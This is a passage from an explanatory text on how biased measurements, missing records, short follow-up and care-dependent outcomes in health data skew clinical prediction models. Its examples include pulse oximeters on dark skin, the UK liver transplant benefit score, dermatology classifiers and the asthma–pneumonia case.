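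Two weaknesses of these studies are that they used recorded race in place of skin colour and that their main figures depend on which patients had an arterial sample. Suppose an oximeter misses 20% of patients with low oxygen in each of two groups. If 10% of the sampled patients in one group have low oxygen and 20% in the other, hidden low oxygen will affect 2% of the first group's sampled patients and 4% of the second's, although the device is equally accurate for both. This could affect the results, because doctors took arterial samples in 5.6% of encounters with White patients and only 2.8% of those with Black patients. Wong and colleagues report that the groups had similar scores for heart and lung failure, which makes a large difference in illness less likely.

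A British study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), avoided both problems by measuring the skin colour of 903 intensive-care patients with an instrument and comparing patients with the same true oxygen level. It tested five cheap fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to people with covid-19 at home, and collected 11,018 oximeter readings, each paired with a blood value.

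At the same true level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for a typical patient with light skin. This difference matters because the NHS told people at home to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true level was 92% or lower, the share with a reading above 94% ranged, depending on the device, from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin.

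A small shift can have such a large effect because many readings fall near the cut-off. Suppose patients with a true level of 92% get readings that average 93%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 31% of the readings will be above the 94% cut-off. If the average rises by 1.5 points, to 94.5%, about 60% will be above it.

The oximeters did give fewer false alarms for patients with darker skin. They tended to read too low when oxygen was high, so at those levels a higher reading could be closer to the truth. Martin and colleagues cite two earlier studies of about 400 patients each that disagreed about whether skin colour affects accuracy, but both judged skin colour by eye. The patients in Martin and colleagues' own study were critically ill, and poor blood flow to the fingers can make the error worse, so results might differ for people using oximeters at home.

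### Scores and models that use the reading

The NHS rule for people at home is a score with one feature, the oximeter reading, so an error in the reading is also an error in the score. The same error can also skew diagnoses based on more complicated scores.

Sleep study staff assess the severity of sleep apnoea by counting how often a patient's breathing is disturbed. Under one standard rule, a disturbance counts only if the oxygen reading drops by at least 4 percentage points. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a test of this rule by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues in two large groups of Americans. The share of airflow disturbances that met the rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. Scoring by changes in heart rate showed no comparable gap.

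If an oximeter is correct at 96% oxygen saturation but reads one point too high at 92%, a true drop of 4 points appears as 3 and doesn't count. An oximeter that always read one point too high would not cause this, because the error would cancel when one reading was subtracted from the other. The study compared people by race, so differences in the body's response to disturbed breathing could also explain part of the gap.

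Doctors commonly use 15 disturbances an hour as the boundary between mild and moderate sleep apnoea. A patient with 18 would be recorded as having mild apnoea if a fifth of the disturbances went uncounted. A model trained to predict the recorded severity would then learn to expect milder disease in Black patients. Azarbarzin wants better measurements and does not propose separate thresholds by race, which would resemble the race adjustments in some kidney and lung formulas.

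Oximeter errors affect intensive-care scores less directly. The SOFA score adds up signs of failure in organs such as the lungs, heart and kidneys, and its standard version uses the oxygen level in arterial blood. But most patients have no arterial sample, so to score them, analysts have to estimate that level, often from an oximeter reading.

Even with a sample, the total SOFA score can give little warning that a patient will get worse. In the data of Wong and colleagues, Black patients with hidden low oxygen averaged 4.98 at the time of the sample, slightly better than the 5.26 of other Black patients. A day later they averaged 8.17, compared with 7.26 for the others. White patients with hidden low oxygen also had scores similar to those of other White patients at first and worse scores a day later. The study can't show that the misleading reading made patients worse, since low oxygen is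 dangerous whether or not anyone notices it.

Barbosa da Silva and colleagues argue that models trained on skewed oximeter readings may reproduce or even intensify the error. Their policy paper does not measure this in a trained model. The size of the effect must depend on how the model uses the reading. The reading may matter little if it is one of fifty features and breathing rate and blood tests carry the same information, but a model trained with the reading as its label learns the whole error.

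The amount of harm the error has done to patients is also uncertain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but found too little evidence to conclude firmly whether the clinical consequences differ between patient groups.

### Rules for oximeters in the United States and Britain

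According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, the first reports of problems with darker skin are nearly 40 years old. Even so, the current international standard requires tests on only ten people and has no requirement about skin colour, as Martin and colleagues point out. It relies on a single measure of accuracy:

A_RMS = √(average error² + scatter²)

A_RMS squares each error, which removes its direction. If an oximeter reads 0.75 points too low for patients with light skin and 0.75 points too high for patients with dark skin, with the same scatter, A_RMS is identical in both groups even though their readings differ by 1.5 points at the same true level. That difference is as large as the biggest average gap in the British study. Manufacturers still advertise with this measure. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable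 SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports a figure of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a sensor newly cleared in the United States, but that figure alone can't rule out a gap between groups.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed stricter tests for pulse oximeters in non-binding draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft recommends that manufacturers test at least 150 people with a wide range of skin colours and report how the average error varies with skin colour. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA also wants makers of oximeters already on the market to re-evaluate them, and plans to publish a list of devices that perform equally well across skin colours.

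Martin and colleagues consider the proposed limit too generous. It would allow the average error to differ by 1.5 points between light and dark skin. In their study, gaps of up to that size led to large differences in missed cases. The FDA has also been slow to finalize the guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency put the final version among its second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

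The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency doesn't approve devices directly. It expects oximeters to meet the international standard, but this isn't mandatory. Clinical Services Journal's *New action to tackle ethnic and other biases in medical devices* reports that the agency now asks applicants to describe how they will address bias, and that NHS guidance mentions the limitations of oximeters on darker skin.

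In an earlier statement, since published by the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, the MHRA (2025) said it was "not aware of any incidents" of harm from the effect of skin colour on oximeters. Such incidents are hard to notice because clinicians have no reason to check a reassuring reading with a blood sample.

### Knee pain that the grade leaves out

An expert's rating can have the same kind of error as an instrument. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, and Black patients report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grade doesn't measure.

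Pierson and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to look for such damage. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes their data, which came from a long-term study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295.

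A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have learned to overlook whatever the grades overlook. Pierson and colleagues trained theirs to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained among patients with equal severity, using a regression of this form:

pain = a + g × (1 if the patient is Black, 0 if White) + s × severity

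Here g is the part of the pain gap that severity doesn't explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black patients report 10 points more pain on average. If g is 9 when severity is measured by the radiologist's grade and 5 when it is measured by the network's score, the grade explains 1 point of the gap and the score explains 5.

The actual result was similar in proportion. According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network predicted patients' reported pain 61% better than the traditional measures, and accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap. (The 61% is a relative improvement, so it doesn't tell us how much of a person's pain an X-ray can predict.)

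Radiologists could produce this result without treating anyone differently if the error is in the grading scale. The scale might count only one of two equally painful kinds of damage. If Black patients have more of the uncounted kind, a radiologist who applies the rules identically to everyone will still give them lower grades than equally damaged White patients.

Changing the label from the grade to reported pain is the same kind of repair as changing it from cost to chronic conditions, but here the researchers set out to find a remedy. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes that aim as what was new about the study.

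### Is reported pain a better label?

Reported pain is also a measurement, and its error may differ between groups. *Machine Learning and ECG‐Derived Biomarkers for Objective Pain Assessment* notes that pain scores depend on a patient's ability to communicate and that the people providing care can influence them. Booker, Morais and Merriwether (2023), in *Advancing critical discovery of novel approaches to understanding and eliminating pain inequities*, describe racial, ethnic and social biases in both the reporting and the management of pain. If people in one group choose a higher number for the same sensation, a difference in how they report pain could appear as knee damage in the output of a model trained on those numbers.

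The best reply is that the network's only input was the X-ray, which doesn't show differences in how people use a pain scale. If a score calculated from the image explains part of the gap, that part must be related to something in the image.

But the network could be detecting race itself. If it can identify a patient's race from a knee X-ray, as some models can from a chest X-ray, it can predict more pain for Black patients without finding any damage. One way to test this is to check how well the score predicts pain among Black patients alone, where identifying race gives no advantage. If the score does predict pain in that group, that would be good evidence of damage that the grade misses.

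Much of the gap remains unexplained even with the network's score, and the X-ray can't show why. Some of it may come from differences in how people report pain. Some may be real pain caused by soft-tissue damage, which X-rays show poorly, or by worse pain treatment, which doesn't change the image.

Whether reported pain is the right label also depends on the decision. A doctor choosing a painkiller wants to know how much the patient hurts, and has no better source than the patient. A surgeon considering a knee replacement needs to know whether a new joint would relieve the pain. Neither the radiologist's grade nor the network's score measures that directly.

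### Doubt in doctors' notes

Patients' accounts usually reach the record through a doctor, who may not believe them. "She has chest pain" and "she claims to have chest pain" describe the same complaint, but the word "claims" gives the next reader reason to doubt it.

In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13,065,081 notes about 1.5 million patients at one American health system. They looked for terms that question a patient's honesty, such as "claims", "insists" and "malingering", and terms that question the patient's ability to give an accurate account, such as "poor historian". They also counted praise, such as "good historian".

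The doubting terms appeared in 106,523 notes (0.82%), and praise appeared in 0.26%. By the study's counts, about 7 in 1,000 notes on White patients and 11 in 1,000 notes on Black patients contained doubting language.

Part of that difference came from other ways the groups differed. Beach and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, insurance, use of an interpreter, addiction, severe mental illness, department and type of clinician. The table gives the adjusted odds compared with notes on White patients, where 1 means no difference.

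| Patients | Any doubting term | Doubt about honesty | Doubt about ability to give an account | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Asian | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

At the rate found in White patients' notes, an odds ratio of 1.29 amounts to about two extra doubting notes per 1,000. The adjustment could understate the difference if doctors are also too quick to record addiction or mental illness in Black patients. However, "drug seeking" and similar phrases were less common in notes on Black patients. Beach and colleagues suspect that doctors avoid these words because they know the stereotype.

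How rare doubting language is depends on the definition. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* used a broader one and found doubting language in most of the 54,936 hospital admission notes it studied. The language was again more common in notes on Black patients. But much of what the broader definition catches isn't doubt, because it includes traditional phrases such as "patient denies fever", which many doctors write out of habit. The narrower definition probably misses a good deal of real doubt.

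Neither count proves a group-dependent error in the strict sense. Proof would require comparing patients whose accounts were equally accurate, and nobody had checked the accounts. Some patients misremember or mislead, and a doctor may write "poor historian" after asking poor questions. Beach and colleagues argue that the pattern across millions of notes points to bias, but they make no claim about any single note.

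The researchers could not detect doubt from keywords alone, because "he insists he has stopped drinking" questions a patient's honesty and "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" doesn't. People labelled 2,337 excerpts, which the researchers used to train and test a language model that had already learned from clinical text. It classified 92% of excerpts correctly, which shows that a model can learn to detect doubt from the text.

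However, the researchers trained that model to find doubt. A model trained to predict illness would use doubting language only if it helped to predict the label. Such language would help if doctors ordered fewer tests for patients they didn't believe and analysts counted untested patients as healthy. Doubted patients would then have a lower recorded risk than equally ill patients whom doctors believed, and a model that learned these data perfectly would predict a lower risk for patients whose notes contained the word "claims".

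Terms this rare would have little effect on a model's average predictions. At most 7% of the patients in the study would have a doubting note, even if every such note concerned a different patient. For those patients the effect could be large, and it could last, because later doctors read the old notes. Beach and colleagues cite evidence that stigmatising language in a record affects the attitudes and decisions of clinicians who read it.

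They suggest designing AI note-drafting tools to avoid such language. This would spare patients the insult and might stop the doubt from spreading to later readers. But patients would still miss any test that the first doctor decided not to order, and analysts would lose one of the few visible signs that the doctor hadn't believed the patient.

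## Records that are thin, cut short or drawn from other patients

A doctor who doubts a patient may write a sceptical note. Or the doctor may write nothing and order no tests, which leaves a gap in the record instead of an error. A gap can be a missing fact, like Denise's blank family history. Follow-up can also end before a disease has had time to appear, and some patients never enter the dataset.

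Analysts can create new errors when they handle gaps in records. The review *Prediction and diagnosis of depression using machine learning* mentions one study that counted patients with no recorded smoking status as non-smokers, and another that removed patients with less than 18 months of visits.

### What "missing at random" means

A value is missing at random if, among patients who are alike in everything the table records, the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the missing value:

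P(missing | recorded facts, missing value) = P(missing | recorded facts)

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can still follow a strong pattern. Suppose a clinic has 500 younger patients with an average systolic blood pressure of 120 and 500 older patients with an average of 140, so the overall average is 130. Staff measure 100 of the younger patients and 400 of the older ones, and the average reading is 136. If chance alone decided whom they measured within each age group, analysts can correct the error by averaging each group separately and weighting the two averages equally, which gives 130.

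Now suppose the 100 younger patients came in because of headaches, and their average is 135. The same correction gives 137.5, which is far too high. These values are missing not at random, because younger patients with high blood pressure were more likely to have a reading. If the table doesn't mention headaches, the analysts would need the missing readings to tell which situation they are in.

*Potential source of bias in AI models* cites a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 prediction tools based on health records did not account for missing data. Other developers fill each gap with a normal value, assuming that doctors skip a test only when the result would be normal. When that assumption is wrong, some patients with abnormal values are recorded as normal, just as counting untested patients as healthy mislabels those who are sick.

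### Conditions that patients report and records lack

To find out whether people with poor access to care have less complete records, researchers need a second source of information about the same people. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) used patients' own reports in the preprint *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*. (Nature Health published the study in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*.) The data came from All of Us, an American research programme whose volunteers answer surveys and share their medical records.

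Of the 134,513 participants in the preprint, 43% had trouble affording care in the past year, 35% delayed it, and many had both problems. Reasons for delaying care included out-of-pocket costs, nervousness and not being able to get time off work. The remaining 46% had neither problem, which the researchers call standard care.

For each of 37 conditions, Zink and colleagues counted how many of the people who reported having it had no mention of it in their records. The records of people with cost problems or delays were significantly less complete for 29 of the conditions (78%). Hypertension was missing from the records of 47% of the people in this group who reported it, compared with 41% of those with standard care. The figures for depression were 64% and 60%.

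These differences are small compared with the gaps that both groups share. All of Us receives records only from participating clinics, so a diagnosis made elsewhere may not appear. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* examines the gaps left when people get care from several providers. In a regression that held the condition constant, poor access lowered the chance that a reported condition was in the record by about 1 percentage point. The drop was 2 points when the researchers searched only the previous year of records, as many prediction models do. Patients' reports can also be wrong; for instance, drug use disorder often appeared in the records of people who hadn't reported it.

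Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict who would get a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years, using data from 52,046 people with no diabetes on record.

| Group | Sensitivity using records alone |
|---|---|
| Standard care | 66.4% |
| Trouble affording care | 58.2% |
| Delayed care | 57.0% |

The largest gap was 9.4 percentage points. Adding patient-reported conditions raised sensitivity for people with cost problems by 11.2 points, to 69.4%, and nearly closed the gaps. Adding only information on who had standard care helped much less.

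The size of the gap is less certain than the preprint's confidence intervals imply. Only about 0.7% of the people who delayed care, roughly 130, were diagnosed with diabetes. With so few cases, chance alone could shift a sensitivity of 57% by about 8 points in either direction, yet the intervals are less than 2 points wide. The differences in AUC between the groups were not significant.

The gain from self-reports may also come partly from diagnoses that patients had already received at another clinic. The study excluded people whose records showed diabetes, but not people who said they had it. If the added features included diabetes itself, the model could have picked up some of these existing diagnoses, which would still be useful to a hospital but would not be early detection. The label was a recorded diagnosis, and Zink and colleagues could not check its accuracy, so the model may have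 missed more illness among people with poor access to care than the table suggests.

### When filling the gaps barely changes the difference between groups

A hospital can test the effect of missing information by filling it in and running the model again. Teeple, Smith and colleagues did this in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, with a model that helps emergency departments decide who can safely wait. The model uses age, vital signs, the main complaint and the problem list, where clinicians record a patient's current and past conditions. The data covered 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore.

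The researchers trained the model on the lists as they stood when patients arrived. They then tested it twice, once with those lists and once with the fuller lists from the end of each visit. The table shows how well it predicted hospital admission.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC with the list on arrival | 0.773 | 0.741 |
| AUC with the list at the end of the visit | 0.830 | 0.799 |
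| Sensitivity with the list on arrival | 58% | 61% |
| Sensitivity with the list at the end of the visit | 73% | 77% |

The fuller lists helped both groups by similar amounts, but the false alarm rate also rose, by 2.8 percentage points for Black patients and 5.2 for White patients. Teeple and colleagues concluded that missing problem-list entries were unlikely to be causing large racial differences in this model's performance.

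One reason is that the lists were about equally incomplete on arrival, when they were empty at 35.6% of visits by Black patients and 36.3% of visits by White patients. Missing information lowers accuracy, but when both groups' lists lack it to a similar degree, it doesn't necessarily favour either group.

However, the experiment could have missed some of the effect. By the end of the visit, 24.1% of the lists for Black patients were still empty, compared with 20.3% for White patients, so the "complete" data were less complete for Black patients. Black patients were also more likely to leave before a clinician could see them and update their lists. The overall gains, though, are probably too large, because admitted patients stay longer and have more time to collect diagnoses. A long list at the end of a visit is therefore partly a sign of the outcome the model was meant to predict. Leaving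 out sepsis and acute kidney injury, which often start during a stay, did not change the results, but it would not remove this problem for other conditions.

Getzen, Long and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Mining for Equitable Health* (2023) and removed facts from intensive-care records. Facts in a record tend to go missing together. A patient whose diabetes isn't on file usually has no insulin on file either, so a model can't infer the diabetes from the insulin. When the researchers used a map of such connections to decide what to delete, accuracy fell more than when they deleted entries independently. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Getzen and Long said the harm was greater for Black patients than for White patients, with strong disparities in predictions of hypertension and diabetes.

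This simulation shows what unequal gaps in records can do, but not how large the gaps are in real hospitals, because the researchers chose how much to delete. Its result is compatible with the one from Johns Hopkins, because missing facts widen the difference between groups when one group is missing more of them, or when the model has no other source for the same information. Emergency department staff measure everyone's pulse and blood pressure on arrival, so an old diagnosis may matter less to a model used there than to one that predicts diabetes two years ahead.

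### When the timing of a test predicts better than the result

A gap in the record can also be informative. If doctors order a test mainly for patients who worry them, the order is evidence of illness before the result comes back. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured the strength of that evidence by studying 272 laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and predicting who would be alive three years later.

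For 233 of the tests (86%), simply having had the test was significantly associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Most were associated with a higher risk of death. Patients who had a white blood cell count, for example, had 1.45 times the odds of dying. But 22 tests were associated with better survival, including cholesterol tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

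The timing could outweigh the result, as the figures for white blood cell counts show.

| White blood cell count | When the patient had the test | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | At 4 am | 85.4% |
| Too low | At 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Too high | At 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Too low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |
| Too high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

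Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient in hospital. The time of a test therefore reflects things the doctor noticed but may not have recorded elsewhere, such as how the patient looked. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped predict it.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, each using one kind of test plus age, sex and race. The hour of a blood test would presumably add less to a model that already includes diagnoses and drugs. For most tests, timing and result together gave the best predictions, so the researchers recommend explicitly including timing in models instead of treating it as noise. They also warn that such a model might work only at the hospitals that supplied the data, because other hospitals have different routines.

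The same problem can arise between groups of patients within one hospital, because a test order reflects a doctor's concern only if the patient has reached a doctor. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients in each group are seriously ill. In a well-served group, doctors test 60 of the 100 and also 90 of the other 900. Of the 850 untested patients, 40 are seriously ill, or 4.7%. In a group with poor access to care, doctors test only 20 of the ill patients and 27 of the others. Of the 953 untested patients, 80 are seriously ill, or 8.4%. A model trained on the well-served group will give all untested patients a risk of 4.7%, and so underestimate the risk for untested patients in the group with poor access.

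The hour of a test can instead make a model overestimate risk. If Denise goes to the emergency department at 4 am because her shift has just ended, a model trained on the Boston records may treat the time as a sign of danger.

Such patterns also affect models that use many tests at once. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors test patients more often as their disease gets worse. Its developers trained a separate model to fill in missing laboratory values, since routine panels rarely include all 39 measurements used in the study. The final model still received some information about which patients had which tests, and the developers ran extra analyses to measure how much that information contributed.

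### Follow-up that ends too soon

A label such as "heart attack within five years" requires five years of records. Suppose two groups each have a 2% risk of a heart attack every year, or about 10% over five years. Everyone in group A keeps the same insurer throughout, but half of group B change insurers after one year and their records stop. If analysts treat everyone without a recorded heart attack as healthy, the five-year risk appears to be 10% in group A and 6% in group B.

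Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that handles follow-up of different lengths, avoids this error by counting people only while their records last. It works if people who leave have the same later risk as similar people who stay. This condition is the counterpart of "missing at random", and it fails badly when a record stops because the patient has died.

*An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared a database of lung cancer records with a more complete register of deaths. Among patients whose deaths the database missed, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying, and 74% within four months. These patients seemed to have left when they had died. The missed deaths made median survival look about half a month too long for patients whose first treatment was platinum chemotherapy. In a simulated database that captured only 63.4%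 of deaths, the error grew to 3.3 months.

### Five years of benefit from a new liver

Even complete follow-up can be too short for the decision a model informs. Since 2018, the United Kingdom has offered most livers from deceased donors according to a transplant benefit score. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The score combines two models built from national transplant records, one predicting a patient's survival on the waiting list and the other predicting survival with the liver on offer.

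NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as the difference between the two predictions over five years. If S(t) is the chance of being alive after t years, then

score = ∫₀⁵ S_transplant(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_waiting(t) dt

Each integral is the average time that a patient would live within the next five years. Any time after that counts for nothing.

The table compares two imaginary patients. The figures for the first five years are close to the typical predictions at Edinburgh's transplant unit for patients aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over. The lifetime figures are invented.

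| Years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| With a transplant, first five years only | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Benefit counted by the score | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| With a transplant, whole life | 30 | 12 |
| Benefit over a whole life | 27.6 | 11.3 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. In the terms used for the cost model, life within five years is a proxy label for life gained, so even a model that predicted it perfectly would make the same error.

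Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the designers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would understate the benefit for younger people. The issue drew wide attention in 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had found out by accident that the score existed. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

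In an analysis published in 2024, the Edinburgh researchers modelled the score using the records of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease. Older and younger patients were equally ill by three standard measures, but the median score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger. According to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

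The five-year limit doesn't explain the whole difference. The score also depends on a prediction that younger patients will survive about three times as long without a transplant (861 days compared with 263), even though their disease is equally severe. That may be partly true, since younger bodies can withstand more. But a patient's waiting-list record ends at transplant, and if the sickest younger patients used to get livers quickly, the remaining records would make waiting look safer for young people than it is. The Edinburgh researchers name the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data as possible sources of error.

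The scheme's defenders can point out that after it began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates became similar across age groups. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it saves more lives than the old system, but they doubt that predicting benefit is the reason. Because of the limit, the score predicts that nearly everyone will live about four and a half of the five years after a transplant, so it mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without one. Giving livers to the patients in most immediate danger is a defensible policy, but the scheme was meant to maximise years of life.

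A longer limit would add uncertainty, because estimating survival 30 years after a transplant requires data from patients who had the operation 30 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different. Still, a rough estimate of survival in those later years may be better than giving them no value.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022 to correct a different problem affecting patients with cancer, but kept the five-year limit. It then began a formal review of the whole scheme. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups argued that longer-term data now exist and asked for more weight on the years beyond the limit. By December 2025 the review was complete and implementation was about to begin, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*.

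### Patients who aren't in the data

The cancer problem came from combining data on different patients. The score used separate models for people with and without liver cancer, each built from its own data source. For otherwise identical patients, the models predicted longer survival on the waiting list with cancer than without it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. Finding the fault required comparing the two models' predictions for the same patient.

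More often, a group has few records in the data. *A Conference (Missingness in Action) to Address Missingness in Data and AI* notes that even the largest clinical datasets cover a small fraction of the population, mainly the communities that have had the best access to care.

Skin disease is a well-studied case, because many collections of training images contain few photographs of dark skin. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested three models that judge whether a skin lesion is cancerous. They used 656 photographs of 570 patients at Stanford. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. They compared patients with the darkest skin to patients with the lightest skin, matching them by type of diagnosis, age and sex.

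| Share of cancers the model detected | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% |

The third model missed most cancers on skin of every colour. Each percentage in the table comes from fewer than 50 cancers, but the differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The models also did much worse overall than in their original tests, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.67 instead of about 0.9. That drop is harder to interpret, because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that are difficult to judge by eye.

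When Daneshjou and colleagues trained the models further on some of the new photographs, the gap in performance between light and dark skin closed. This suggests that a shortage of suitable images had caused much of the gap. But the test was small, and the new training and test images came from the same clinics, so the retrained models might perform worse elsewhere.

The added photographs helped because they had biopsy results. Many image collections rely on dermatologists' opinions instead, and the dermatologists in the same study also did worse on dark skin. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap in a larger experiment with photographs of 46 skin diseases. Specialists and general doctors were both about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from an AI system made both groups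 of doctors more accurate, but widened the gap between skin tones for the general doctors.

If experts miss more disease in one group, adding patients labelled by the same experts won't help much. Suppose that 20% of a certain kind of lesion on dark skin are cancerous, and that dermatologists judging by eye recognise 60% of those cancers and never mistake a harmless lesion for cancer. A model trained on 10,000 photographs labelled this way will estimate the risk at very close to 12%, which is 8 percentage points too low, and training it on a million would leave the error about the same. With only 200 biopsied lesions, chosen at random, the estimate would typically be within about 3 points of the correct 20%, and more biopsies would improve it.

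Adding patients from a group therefore helps only as far as the group's labels are accurate. Recruiting another 10,000 people with poor access to care into All of Us would make the diabetes model's estimates for that group more stable, but diagnoses from clinics outside the programme would still be missing. Surveying existing participants about past illnesses can recover some of those diagnoses.

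## Outcomes that reflect the care patients received

Survival depends on treatment as well as illness, so a model that predicts death from hospital records also learns which patients got good care in the past. Even if a hospital tested everyone with accurate instruments, followed every patient for as long as necessary and never lost a file, its records of who lived and who died would be correct but would still reflect the care each patient received.

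### Three questions about the same patient

Write Y₁ for the outcome a patient would have with a certain treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it. Only one of the two ever happens. Let π(x) be the share of past patients with features x who got the treatment. If doctors chose among these patients for reasons unrelated to the outcome, then

P(Y = 1 | x) = π(x) × P(Y₁ = 1 | x) + [1 − π(x)] × P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

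A model trained on the records estimates the left-hand side of the formula, which is what happened to such patients under past care. A doctor deciding whether someone can safely go without the treatment needs to know the risk without it, P(Y₀ = 1 | x). Someone comparing how sick two groups are needs to know what would happen under equal care, which means putting the same π into the formula for both.

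The answers can be opposite. In this table, the outcome is death from pneumonia, the treatment is intensive care, and all the figures are invented.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share who got intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 5% | 5% |
| Risk of death without it | 20% | 12% |
| Risk under past care | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| Risk if 20% of each group got intensive care | 17% | 10.6% |

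Patients with asthma appear to be at lower risk than other patients under past care, but they would be at higher risk without intensive care or if both groups received the same care.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

The table is modeled on a real case from the mid-1990s. An American research project was comparing ways to predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program, which produced human-readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these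 patients home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns nobody had noticed. One might perhaps be that pregnant women have a lower risk, since they also get aggressive treatment.

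Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, in which 10.86% of the 14,199 patients died. They built a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect every term. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 versus 0.843). It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and did the same for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

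A doctor can delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it treats asthma as harmless, which still underestimates the risk if these patients are in more danger without intensive care. Changing it requires someone to decide how much asthma should raise the risk, which is hard to estimate from the records because few patients with asthma went without intensive care. Retraining the model without the asthma column could restore part of the original pattern, because the model could learn it from wheezing, which is also a feature.

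The lower risk of patients with asthma may reflect fast treatment as well as intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, these patients have less risk, but "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

### Same disease, fewer operations

In the asthma case, a group looked healthier than it was because it received better care. Data can also mislead when a group receives worse care, by making treatment seem less worthwhile for that group than it is. Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 patients with the same tumour, and that an operation helps both groups equally.

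| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the operation | 700 | 300 |
| Five-year survival with the operation | 70% | 70% |
| Five-year survival without it | 30% | 30% |
| Survival on record, and the model's prediction | 58% | 42% |
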